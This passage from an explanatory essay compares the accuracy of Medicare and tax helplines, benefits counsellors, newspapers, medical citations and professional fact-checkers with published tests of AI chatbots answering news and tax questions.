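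The insurers' trade association complained that GAO had marked staff on information they were forbidden to discuss, as ThinkAdvisor's *GAO Pans Drug Plan Call Centers* (2006) reported. CMS similarly argued that naming the cheapest plan could count as steering callers towards a product, which its marketing rules often prohibit. GAO answered that the rules allowed help based on objective information. One centre gave complete answers to 88% of the three-drug calls, so the question was answerable. At three centres, some staff cited a company policy against naming a cheapest plan while their colleagues named one.

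Even if the objection is sound, it affects only the two cost questions. On the other three, staff gave complete answers in about 42% of calls, which is still lower than the 1-800-MEDICARE results.

### Benefits counsellors

The GAO tests are about twenty years old, and some of the questions concern programmes that no longer exist. *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs* (Dugan, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent baseline. The assistance programmes receive about $70 million a year in federal money and offer free individual advice from trained staff and volunteers. The government promotes them as an unbiased alternative to insurance brokers, who may earn more from some plans than others. For many older Americans, a counsellor is a realistic alternative to an AI service.

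The researchers hired mystery shoppers aged 55 or over, who made 306 attempts to get advice at 131 sites in 16 states between September 2023 and August 2024. Some posed as people about to join Medicare. Others said they also had Medicaid, the state and federal programme for people on low incomes. Five specialists reviewed the scripts and the elements of a complete answer. The shoppers completed 184 consultations, which averaged about 36 minutes in the Medicare-only scenario and 25 minutes in the Medicaid scenario.

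Across the 19 scored questions, an average of 40.0% of counsellors' answers were accurate and complete, and 34.3% were accurate but incomplete. A further 18.1% gave no substantive information (for example, they only advised the caller to contact the insurer), and 6.7% were incorrect. Results varied widely between questions, as a selection of them shows.

| Topic | Complete | Incomplete | Not substantive | Incorrect |
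|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care, Medicare only | 86% | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Keeping an employer's insurance | 63% | 23% | 3% | 11% |
| When to enrol and when to change coverage | 57% | 33% | 7% | 3% |
| A named plan's limit on out-of-pocket costs | 47% | 11% | 28% | 14% |
| Whether a named doctor is in a named plan's network | 26% | 0% | 65% | 9% |
| Long-term care, with Medicaid | 10% | 59% | 9% | 21% |
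| Traditional Medicare compared with private plans | 6% | 89% | 6% | 0% |

The last row shows how strongly a completeness rule can affect a score. No counsellor gave a false answer about the difference between traditional Medicare and the private plans, and 94% said something accurate about it, but only 5 of 88 covered every point on the researchers' list. Few people would cover every point in conversation, and callers could ask about whatever was missing. An AI system that answers every question with several paragraphs would have an advantage under this rule, even if it had no more information than the counsellors.

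The answers to the two questions on long-term care show a more serious failure. For a person with Medicaid, the full answer is that Medicaid, not Medicare, would pay if the person met further financial and medical-need conditions. One counsellor in five wrongly said either that Medicare covered such care or that Medicaid did not.

GAO's 2004 test and the later one by Dugan and colleagues can be roughly compared on one topic, because both asked how joining Medicare fits with insurance from an employer. The 1-800-MEDICARE staff in GAO's test answered accurately in 59% of calls, and the counsellors in the later test gave a complete answer in 63% of consultations. If refusals are not counted as wrong answers, the wrong-answer rates are about 13% and 11%. The wording and scoring differed, but the results do not suggest that people answer this kind of question much better than they did two decades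 ago.

Shoppers who met a counsellor in person got complete answers more often than those who phoned (51.8% compared with 36.0%) and replies without substance less often (8.9% compared with 21.2%). Incorrect answers were about as common in person (5.1%) as by phone (7.1%). In-person meetings lasted much longer, which may have helped, although extra time made little difference in the Illinois and Maryland libraries. The researchers planned visits at only 20 of the sites, and nearly all took place in the last six months of the study, so some of the gap may come from where and when the shoppers went.

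### Counting failed contacts

All these percentages describe only people who got through. All 45 attempted visits to counsellors succeeded, but only 139 of the 261 phone attempts (53.3%) led to a consultation. When a phone attempt failed, it was most often because the shopper left a message and nobody called back.

Counting failed calls, and assuming those shoppers would have asked the same questions, counsellors fully answered about 19% of the questions phone callers tried to ask (53.3% × 36.0%). This widens the gap between phone and in-person advice from 16 percentage points to 33. It also lowers the wrong-answer rate by phone from 7% to about 4%, because callers who don't get through receive no answer.

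The next table shows the results recalculated over all attempts. Non-answers include failed contacts, refusals, inappropriate replies and replies without substance. The figures for counsellors' incomplete answers are the remainder after subtracting the other categories, so they include a few answers that the researchers could not score.

| Service | Correct and complete | Incomplete | Wrong | Non-answer |
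|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-800-MEDICARE, 2004 | 61% | counted as wrong | 24% | 15% |
| 1-800-MEDICARE, 2006 | 66% | 3% | 18% | 13% |
| Drug-plan call centres, 2006 | 33% | 28% | 21% | 18% |
| Counsellors by phone, 2023–24 | 19% | 19% | 4% | 58% |
| Counsellors in person, 2023–24 | 52% | 34% | 5% | 9% |

Phone counselling has the lowest rate of correct answers among these services, at 19%, but also the lowest rate of wrong answers. As with the Maryland library desks, a chatbot could easily give a higher share of correct answers and still mislead far more people.

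The 19% is best read as the chance of getting a full answer within a couple of days. Dugan and colleagues counted a contact as failed if the shopper had no return call after two attempts within two business days. Some real callers would wait longer or try another office, so more of them would eventually get an answer.

### Tax helplines

The most recent test of a tax helpline produced the lowest score for an ordinary public enquiry line. Auditors made 167 calls to Canada's tax authority between February and May 2025 for the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). They asked general questions that staff could answer without access to a taxpayer's file. Staff answered accurately 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. The share of complete answers on individual taxes was also 17%, so a strict completeness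 rule does not explain the low score.

The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each area. They scored questions about the caller's own account, such as the status of a benefit application, separately from general questions.

| Area | Test calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
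| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Staff did better on the general questions that real callers asked than on those the auditors chose, which suggests that the test questions were harder than usual. But only about a fifth of calls are general, so each percentage in the middle column is probably based on around ten recordings. The auditors asked at most five questions during their own calls, and other questions might have given quite different results.

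Getting through was also difficult. The agency received more than 32 million calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year, and just over 10 million reached a member of staff, after an average wait of 31 minutes. Multiplying these figures by the accuracy rate would be wrong, as with the counsellors, because one person may account for many calls. Many other callers used the automated service, and some presumably found what they needed there.

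An older American result is far higher. After poor results in 2001, the US Internal Revenue Service identified the topics its staff got wrong and trained them before the next filing season. GAO reported that accuracy rose within a year from 79% to 85% on tax law and from 88% to 91% on questions about individual returns. Different questions and scoring rules may account for much of the gap with Canada. Still, the improvement resembles the one that followed training in Maryland's libraries.

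### Agencies' own quality scores

Helpline managers normally measure accuracy by listening to a sample of calls, and they usually report much better results than outside testers. In April 2004 a consultant made 49 test calls to 1-800-MEDICARE about the new drug card and drug benefit. Staff answered accurately between 39% and 69% of the time, depending on the question. In the same month, a subcontractor that monitored the line put staff accuracy at about 94%. GAO explains that the monitoring covered calls on all topics and that an incomplete answer could still pass.

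The gap in Canada was even wider. The Canada Revenue Agency's briefing notes, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), give an accuracy rate of 94% from more than 130,000 of the agency's own reviews, while the auditors found 17% for individual taxes. Wayne Long, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the auditors' 167 calls were a poor sample of the 30 million the agency receives each year (Medicine Hat News, 2025).

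That objection is weak, because a sample's precision depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the total number of calls it represents. If about 50 of the test calls concerned individual taxes, the margin of error around 17% is roughly ten points either way, which is far too small for chance to explain a result of 17% if the true rate were 90%.

Lenient marking does not explain most of the gap either. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada rechecked 51 of the agency's quality reviews. For individual taxes, the agency had rated 87% of the calls accurate and complete, while the auditors found 84% accurate and 74% complete. For business taxes, the agency had passed every call, but the auditors found only half complete. The agency's reviewers overlooked missing information, but their judgments of accuracy were mostly close to the auditors'.

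The agency's high score and the auditors' low one differ mainly because they cover different questions. About 80% of calls concern the caller's own account. In the recordings on individual taxes, staff were 93% accurate on account questions and 50% accurate on general ones, which gives 84% overall in a four-to-one mix. Both scores can therefore be roughly right for the calls they cover.

An AI service that has no access to taxpayers' files can answer only general questions, so its human baseline should also come from general questions. The agency's 94% would be too high a baseline, and the auditors' 17% may be too low because their questions seem to have been harder than the ones people normally ask.

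### AI systems on the same kind of question

None of these tests directly compares helpline staff with AI systems, though the Canadian audit comes closest. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada put six tax questions, two from each area, to Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, and to other publicly available AI tools. Charlie answered two correctly and the public tools answered five. The Office does not say whether it had asked the same questions by phone, and it gives one score for the public tools without naming them.

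The public tools' score of five out of six can't be fairly compared with the 17% for staff, because the staff figure covers only individual taxes and six questions are too few. If each answer were independent and equally likely to be correct, a score of five out of six would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

Charlie's score also reflects its design and the information it held. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as a rule-based system that offered scripted answers. Auditor General Karen Hogan told a committee that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax and so struggled with business questions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*.

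The agency has since replaced it with a generative system, which composes its own replies, as the British government's GOV.UK Chat does. The new version scored about 90% in tests before its release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. Both that figure and the 94% for the agency's staff come from its own testing.

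## Errors in newspapers and journals, and how few are corrected

Printed news should contain fewer errors than the answers librarians and helpline staff give on the spot, because newspaper reporters usually have hours to check a story and an editor often reads it before publication. Researchers test its accuracy by asking the people who appear in a story whether the reporter got it right.

### Surveys of the people in the story

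Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota introduced the source survey in 1936. He mailed 1,000 articles from three Minneapolis daily papers to people named in them and asked them to mark any mistakes. His results cover 591 articles, 46% of which had at least one error, according to a table of such surveys that Jonathan Stray reprints in an essay on news accuracy.

The largest survey in the table is Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005), which covered 14 American newspapers. Maier and his colleagues clipped every bylined local story from the front page and the metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had a fixed number from each paper, usually 400. They left out sports, columns, reviews and editorials. NewsWatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* explains that they mailed the questionnaires only after collecting all the stories, because reporters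 who heard about the survey might have taken more care. Of the 4,800 sources they contacted, 3,287 replied. Those who replied reported at least one error in 61% of the stories, and at least one factual error, such as a wrong name or date, in 48%.

The share of stories with factual errors, the kind Charnley counted, barely changed between 1936 (46%) and 2005 (48%). Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, in a book chapter, nevertheless describe a long rise in American error rates as alarming. The 48% is easy to confuse with the 61%, which also includes stories that sources considered technically correct but misleading. Researchers began to count those separately only in 1967.

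Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the survey in 2008 with five regional papers in each country.

| Country | Stories sent | Replies | With a factual error | With a subjective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,800 | 68% | 48% | 47% |
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 56% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 15% | 52% | 56% |

Porlezza and colleagues call the Italian results exploratory, and even that may overstate their strength. The 52% is based on about 80 flawed stories out of 1,000. The true share could be anywhere from 8%, if every story without a reply was error-free, to 93%, if all of them were flawed. The same assumptions give a range of 33% to 65% for the American survey.

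Most of the factual errors were minor, and American sources rated their severity at 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. The most common were misquotations, in 21% of stories, and inaccurate headlines, in 15%. Sources said numbers were wrong in 13% of stories, but locations in only 2.7% and dates in 2.2%. Short-answer tests such as SimpleQA mostly cover facts like numbers, locations and dates, and never the fairness of headlines, so the 48% greatly overstates how often reporters get such facts wrong.

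### Factual errors and differences of opinion

Sources can be biased judges of a story's accuracy. William Blankenburg reported in 1970 that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. They may also complain about a story because they dislike its angle. In Maier's survey, the most frequent subjective complaint was that the story lacked essential information (28% of stories), followed by distorted quotes (21%) and sensationalism (18%).

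Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, surveyed the sources of local stories in the *San Jose Mercury* and the *San Jose News*, then put their complaints to the reporters. The sources alleged errors in 47% of the 270 stories they returned. Excluding headlines, which reporters do not normally write, they alleged 200 errors. The reporters rejected 78% of them. They accepted 46% of the 84 alleged errors of fact but only 5% of the 116 subjective ones.

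Tillinghast concluded that much of what people perceive as error is a difference of opinion. The reporters admitted about 44 errors. Even if each was in a different story, only 16% of the stories would contain an admitted error, and only 14% an admitted factual error. Tillinghast wrote that reporters admitted mistakes in two stories out of ten, but he confused the number of errors with the number of stories.

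Those figures are probably too low, because reporters have a reason to deny mistakes. Reporters aged 36 or over accepted 40% of the complaints, while younger ones accepted 14%. Tillinghast pointed out that if the sources had been wrong, different groups of reporters should have rejected about the same share.

Error rates also depend on how errors are classified. Tillinghast counted misquotations as subjective because, on close examination, the complaints about them depended more on judgment than on fact. Maier counted them as factual, and they were the most common factual error in his survey, so his 48% would be lower under Tillinghast's rules.

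Porlezza and colleagues describe a 2009 Irish study in which researchers independently checked 54 newspaper items and found errors in 29, or 54%. That error rate is close to what sources report in other studies, though the sample is small. In the same project, only 3.4% of the sources who replied rated the errors they found as serious or very serious.

Researchers can also compare news coverage with official records. *Measuring Media Accuracy* (Soroka, 2023) describes work by Soroka and Christopher Wlezien that compared 21 years of American television coverage of unemployment with the official rate. Coverage on CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC followed the rate more closely than coverage on Fox and MSNBC. This method can rank news outlets on one topic, but it doesn't measure what share of their statements were false.

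### How few errors newspapers correct

Maier then checked how many of the errors were corrected. He used a survey of the sources of 3,600 stories in ten newspapers, which about 69% of the sources had completed. According to Slate, the sources had identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or 1.9%, and no paper corrected more than 4.2%.

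Only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about the error. Some thought it too trivial. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier writes that others expected a correction to achieve little, or feared that the paper would retaliate. Sources said they had reported errors in 130 stories, but the papers corrected only four of them, or 3%. In other surveys, most American editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

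Maier assumed the sources were right. If the papers had agreed with only 46% of the factual complaints, as the San Jose reporters did, there would have been roughly 560 stories to correct instead of 1,220. The papers would have corrected about 4% of them, or 7% of those that sources had complained about.

The number of corrections a newspaper publishes is a poor measure of its accuracy, because it also depends on how many errors people notice and report, and how many the paper is willing to admit. Both can change quickly. The *New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it had begun printing a toll-free number and an email address for readers who wanted to report mistakes. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. Its monthly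 rate of corrections rose more than twentyfold, and its rate of errors is unlikely to have risen that much.

Online publishing makes the count of corrections even less informative, because editors can change or remove a faulty story without a notice. John Russial's survey of 155 American newspapers, described by Maier, found that only half always had a copy editor check stories before posting them online. An unmarked change may give later readers an accurate story, but it isn't counted as a correction. For the same reason, a short list of acknowledged errors from an AI company would be poor evidence that its system is accurate.

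### From errors per story to errors per claim

To compare Maier's 48% with an AI system's error rate per claim, we need an estimate of how many checkable claims a story contains.

If each story makes 20 such claims, and each claim independently has the same probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that a story has no errors is (1 − *p*)^20. In Maier's survey, 52% of stories had no factual error, so *p* = 1 − 0.52^(1/20), or about 3.2%. With 10 claims per story, *p* would be 6.3%, and with 40 it would be 1.6%.

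The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of this calculation. If it were true, a flawed story with 20 claims would contain 1.3 errors on average. In Maier's correction study, flawed stories averaged 2.1, so errors cluster. A reporter who misunderstands an event may get several facts about it wrong.

That study also reports the total number of errors, so we can drop the assumption. About 2,480 sources replied and reported 2,615 errors, or 1.05 per story. At 20 claims per story, the error rate is 5.3%, well above the 3.2% from the formula. The table compares the two methods and includes a low estimate based on the factual errors that the San Jose reporters admitted.

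| Basis of the estimate | 10 claims per story | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% of stories flawed, errors independent | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 1.05 errors per story, no independence needed | 10.5% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| At most 14% of stories flawed, errors independent | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

All these figures also assume that sources can check the whole story. A source may know about only one part of it and miss errors elsewhere, which would make the estimates too low. But people with a complaint may be more likely to return the questionnaire, which would make the estimates too high.

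OpenAI reported that 12.7% of ChatGPT's claims were incorrect with o3 and 4.5% with gpt-5-thinking. The rate for gpt-5-thinking is within the newspaper range if we trust the sources, and far above it if we trust the reporters. A better comparison would require counting the checkable claims in a sample of stories, which would be tedious but not difficult. Without that count, assuming 10 claims per story rather than 40 makes the newspaper error rate about four times higher, which is a larger difference than the one between the two models.

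### AI assistants on questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the test, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not select them for difficulty, which avoids the main weakness of the library tests. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

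Journalists from the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found a significant problem in 45%, the figure news reports usually quote. That figure covers sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact, as well as accuracy. They found significant accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotes, in 20%.

Many of the errors came from old information. When asked in late May 2025 who the pope was, three of the assistants named Francis, who had died in April. One of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006. When a Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied this had happened and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

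The choice of questions made a large difference, as it had in the tests of Medicare helplines. Not counting sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), so hardly any of their failures were non-answers, which library desks and benefits counsellors often gave.

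The journalists graded the assistants but did not answer the questions themselves, so the study has no human baseline. Adding up the ratings for the four assistants gives 1,304 answers (48%) with at least a minor factual inaccuracy. Maier reports that sources found a factual error in the same share of American newspaper stories, but the two figures are not directly comparable because sources were judging news stories and the journalists were grading answers to questions.

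The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the assistants were as accurate as newspapers. An answer to a short question probably contains fewer claims than a newspaper story, so the assistants probably made more errors per claim. Maier's 48% also includes misquotations and faulty headlines, whereas the journalists rated quotes separately and the answers had no headlines. Severity is harder to compare because the journalists judged that 464 answers, or 17%, contained inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader, while Maier's sources rated errors on a seven-point scale with no equivalent threshold.

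The graders also differed. Maier's sources had first-hand knowledge of the events. The journalists who graded the AI answers worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how assistants use their work. The EBU and BBC teams rechecked every significant problem for clear evidence, though, which should have removed some unfair verdicts. In a like-for-like test, a person involved in an event would mark the errors in both a newspaper story and an AI answer about it.

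The study is better evidence about change over time. The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, and the share of answers with any significant problem in the BBC's tests fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the later one. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance could explain that smaller drop. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026, when the models it described, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were more than a year old.

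Newer systems did well on a narrower test. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026. The best chatbots answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, hours after the BBC published the news. Their scores fell by 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* adds that accuracy was lower in Hindi and dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. The researchers took the correct answers from the BBC reports, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the journalists who wrote them were.

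A much less favourable result came from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports giving 3,136 prompts to each of four chatbots and collecting 12,542 responses. It put the chance of a materially flawed answer about the US midterm elections at 90%. However, only about 36% of the answers on elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The other 54% must have failed only for political bias or their choice of sources, such as citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. Reasonable graders may disagree on those matters, much as sources and reporters disagree about emphasis.

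Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that about 30% of responses across all topics had a factual error, with a rate of 26% for questions on settled subjects and 44% for breaking news. ChatGPT was accurate in 91.1% of its responses, Gemini in 75.4%, Claude in 58.9% and Grok in 57.1%. These scores are per response, so differences in response length may explain part of the gap between chatbots.

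It is also unclear how much of the grading people did. Forum AI calls the answers "expert-judged", but The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the company's own AI model graded them, and that experts helped build the model. If the model is stricter than a human expert, or wrong about recent events, all the error rates are affected. Forum AI compared the four chatbots with each other, and there is no score for reporters or election officials answering the same questions.

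Two other tests in 2026 had mixed results. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on topics such as voter registration and mail voting, and found their answers more accurate than before but incomplete and inconsistent. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, but on others they presented outdated figures as current or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some answers also changed from day to day, so two users could receive different information, as callers to the Medicare drug-plan centres did.

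### Citations in medical journals and AI answers

Medical journals provide a second baseline for published text. Their authors work more slowly than newspaper reporters, and their articles go through peer review. Researchers who study "quotation errors" check whether the works an article cites support the statements attached to them. A quotation here is any cited claim, and most are paraphrases. The result is close to an error rate per claim, so it doesn't need to be converted from a figure per document.

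Jergas and Baethge combined 28 such studies in a 2015 meta-analysis. They estimated that sources failed to fully support 25.4% of the claims that cited them, and seriously failed to support 11.9%. Their 2025 update, which covers 46 studies, gives lower estimates of 16.9% and 8.0%. The two analyses include different sets of studies, so the drop does not necessarily mean that authors have become more careful.

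The EBU and BBC study similarly measured whether an assistant's sources supported its claims. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, including answers that cited no source. Gemini accounted for much of this, with problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The study also found significant errors in direct quotes in 12% of the answers that contained them, but this figure is less comparable to the medical studies because it concerns the exact wording.

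The assistants' sourcing error rates are per answer, but the medical error rates are per cited claim. If each answer contained five cited claims and errors were independent, the assistants' rates per claim would be about 3% for Copilot and Perplexity, 5% for ChatGPT and 22% for Gemini. Medical authors make serious errors in 8% of cited claims, so on those assumptions three of the four free assistants of mid-2025 cited their sources at least as reliably as medical authors, and Gemini was much worse. With two cited claims per answer, Copilot and Perplexity would match the medical authors at about 8%, and ChatGPT would be worse at 13%.

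Assistants can also make citation errors that are harder to trace. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes tools that invented links or cited copies of an article instead of the original. A reader who follows an unsuitable reference in a medical journal can see that the cited paper does not support the claim, but an invented link gives the reader no source to check.

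## How often professional fact-checkers agree

The testers of libraries and helplines knew the right answers in advance, but there is no answer key for professional fact-checkers, who research public claims and publish a verdict on each. If the American site PolitiFact rates a senator's claim "Half True", there is no official verdict to compare it with, and a researcher who investigates the claim again only produces another fact-check. Fact-checkers therefore have no measured error rate. Researchers instead measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people who independently judge the same claim reach the same verdict.

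### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high just by chance, since two raters who call nearly everything false will usually match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*), where *A* is the raw agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

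Suppose two checkers judge 100 claims. They both call 75 claims false and 15 true, and they disagree on the other 10, with each checker calling five of those false. Their raw agreement is 90%. Each called 80 claims false, so by chance they would both say "false" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "true" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which makes chance agreement, *C*, 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. If each had called half the claims false, *C* would be 50%, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

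*Decide less, communicate more* (2025) cites a common convention for interpreting kappa: 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which can be used with more than two raters, are interpreted in much the same way.

Correcting for chance agreement matters here because fact-checkers seldom rate claims "true". *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that only 8% of the verdicts in *FACTors* (2025), a dataset of fact-checks from 39 organisations, were "true". Two organisations that each rated 8% of claims "true" at random would still agree about 85% of the time on whether a claim was true.

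### Comparing published verdicts

The highest agreement among fact-checkers is on political advertising. Michelle Amazeen, a mass communications scholar, compared fact-checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives figures for 150 claims in 65 advertisements, each checked by at least two of PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Every combination of outlets agreed on 95% to 100% of claims, or about three disagreements in all.

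Amazeen's scoring rule made agreement easy. According to Poynter (2017), she counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict because she had found that the outlets' rating scales did not match. Fact-checkers also tend to pick advertisements that look wrong, so most of the 150 claims probably got a negative verdict from every fact-checker, and chance agreement would have been high.

Marietta and colleagues (2015) found large discrepancies when they compared the same three outlets on three disputed subjects: whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has and what the national debt will lead to. According to the summary in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the outlets agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed racism. This is a much harder test than Amazeen's, because two outlets can each be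 right about different statements on the debt and still leave their readers with different impressions of it.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact's and the *Post*'s verdicts on individual statements by candidates in the 2016 election. Among 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*, she found 77 claims that both had covered. These made up 24% of the *Post*'s fact-checks but only 7% of PolitiFact's. Lim describes the overlap as one statement in ten, which is right if both outlets' fact-checks are pooled (154 of 1,503). The two outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False".

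Measured agreement can depend heavily on how the steps of a rating scale are merged. In an early draft of his study, Lim reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings, and some publications ran headlines saying that fact-checkers were bad at their jobs. But Poynter checked the tables and found no statement that had been rated at the true end by one outlet and the false end by the other. Lim had cut each five-step scale in two, with "Half True" and Two Pinocchios on the true side and "Mostly False" and Three Pinocchios on the false side. Seven of the supposed opposites were neighbouring ratings on either side of the cut, such as "Half True" and Three Pinocchios. Poynter's writer had run a fact-checking site himself, so he was not neutral, but anyone can verify the point from the tables.

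In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) took 513 statements by Donald Trump as president that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse, and found 77.4% of them in the *Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading claims. They counted "Half True" as a form of falsehood, while in Lim's draft it had counted as a form of truth. The overlap is far larger than Lim's because the *Post* had set out to catalogue everything false that Trump said, whereas in the 2016 campaign both outlets had picked what to check.

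Markowitz and colleagues could compare severity ratings for 109 statements. The correlation was moderate (0.45), although most differences were of one step and only six were of two. They also report nearly complete agreement on whether a statement was true or false, but the *Post*'s database holds no true statements, so an outright conflict could show up only if the *Post* had listed something that PolitiFact rated "True" or "Mostly True". Only one of the 64 statements with those ratings appeared in the database. The researchers may have missed some conflicts, because they searched for these 64 only by exact wording, while for the other 513 they also accepted paraphrases on the same topic.

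In the largest comparison, Lee and colleagues used software to match 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes, a site best known for checking rumours, with 10,710 from PolitiFact. They found 749 pairs that seemed to concern the same claim. These pairs give three very different results, depending on how agreement is defined.

| Rule | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|
| Identical rating | 69.6% |
| "Mostly True" merged with "True", "Mostly False" with "False" | 74.2% |
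| Anything short of a direct contradiction | 99.9% |

For the last row, the researchers read all 228 pairs with different ratings. In 98 of them, Snopes had used a label that PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Satire". In 59, the outlets had stressed different parts of the claim. For example, both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had gone up. Another 57 pairs covered two different claims, such as that five people died in the Capitol riot (true) and that only one did (false). In 13, Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact had called it false, in at least one case a few days later and with more evidence. The one contradiction was over Ben Carson's written statement that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took him to mean immigrants, and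 PolitiFact thought he could have meant any American.

The 99.9% agreement rate is probably too high. It counts ratings that differ only in emphasis as agreement, although a reader would see "False" and "Mostly False" as different verdicts. The researchers also checked for mismatched claims only among pairs whose ratings differed. When they tested the matching software on Lim's hand-matched claims, a quarter of the pairs it proposed were wrong. At that rate, about 130 of the 521 agreeing pairs would also be mismatches, such as two different false claims about the same vaccine. Removing every mismatch would leave the rate of identical ratings at about 70%.

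Estimates of how often fact-checkers check the same claims depend partly on how software matches those claims. *Lost in translation* (2023) estimates that 11.7% of fact-checks worldwide repeat an earlier one, but the share ranges from 7% to 32% depending on how similar two claims must be to count as the same.

In these studies, large American outlets hardly ever disagree about whether a claim is true or false, but they give the same claim different grades roughly three times in ten. Both findings apply only to claims that two outlets chose to check, and PolitiFact's first criterion for choosing a claim is whether it can be verified.

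### Giving fact-checkers the same claims

Other researchers have avoided this selection by hiring fact-checkers and assigning them the material. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three experienced freelancers, who each researched 207 news articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each one. Facebook's software had flagged the articles as widely shared or possibly misleading. The freelancers could answer "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell".

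All three fact-checkers gave the same answer for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. On average, two fact-checkers therefore agreed about 63% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38. On a finer accuracy scale, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, with 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest. The disagreements do not seem to come from carelessness. When the researchers discussed a trial batch of 20 articles with the fact-checkers, they found that the fact-checkers had reasons for disagreeing, and a second panel of four journalists had a similar correlation of 0.67.

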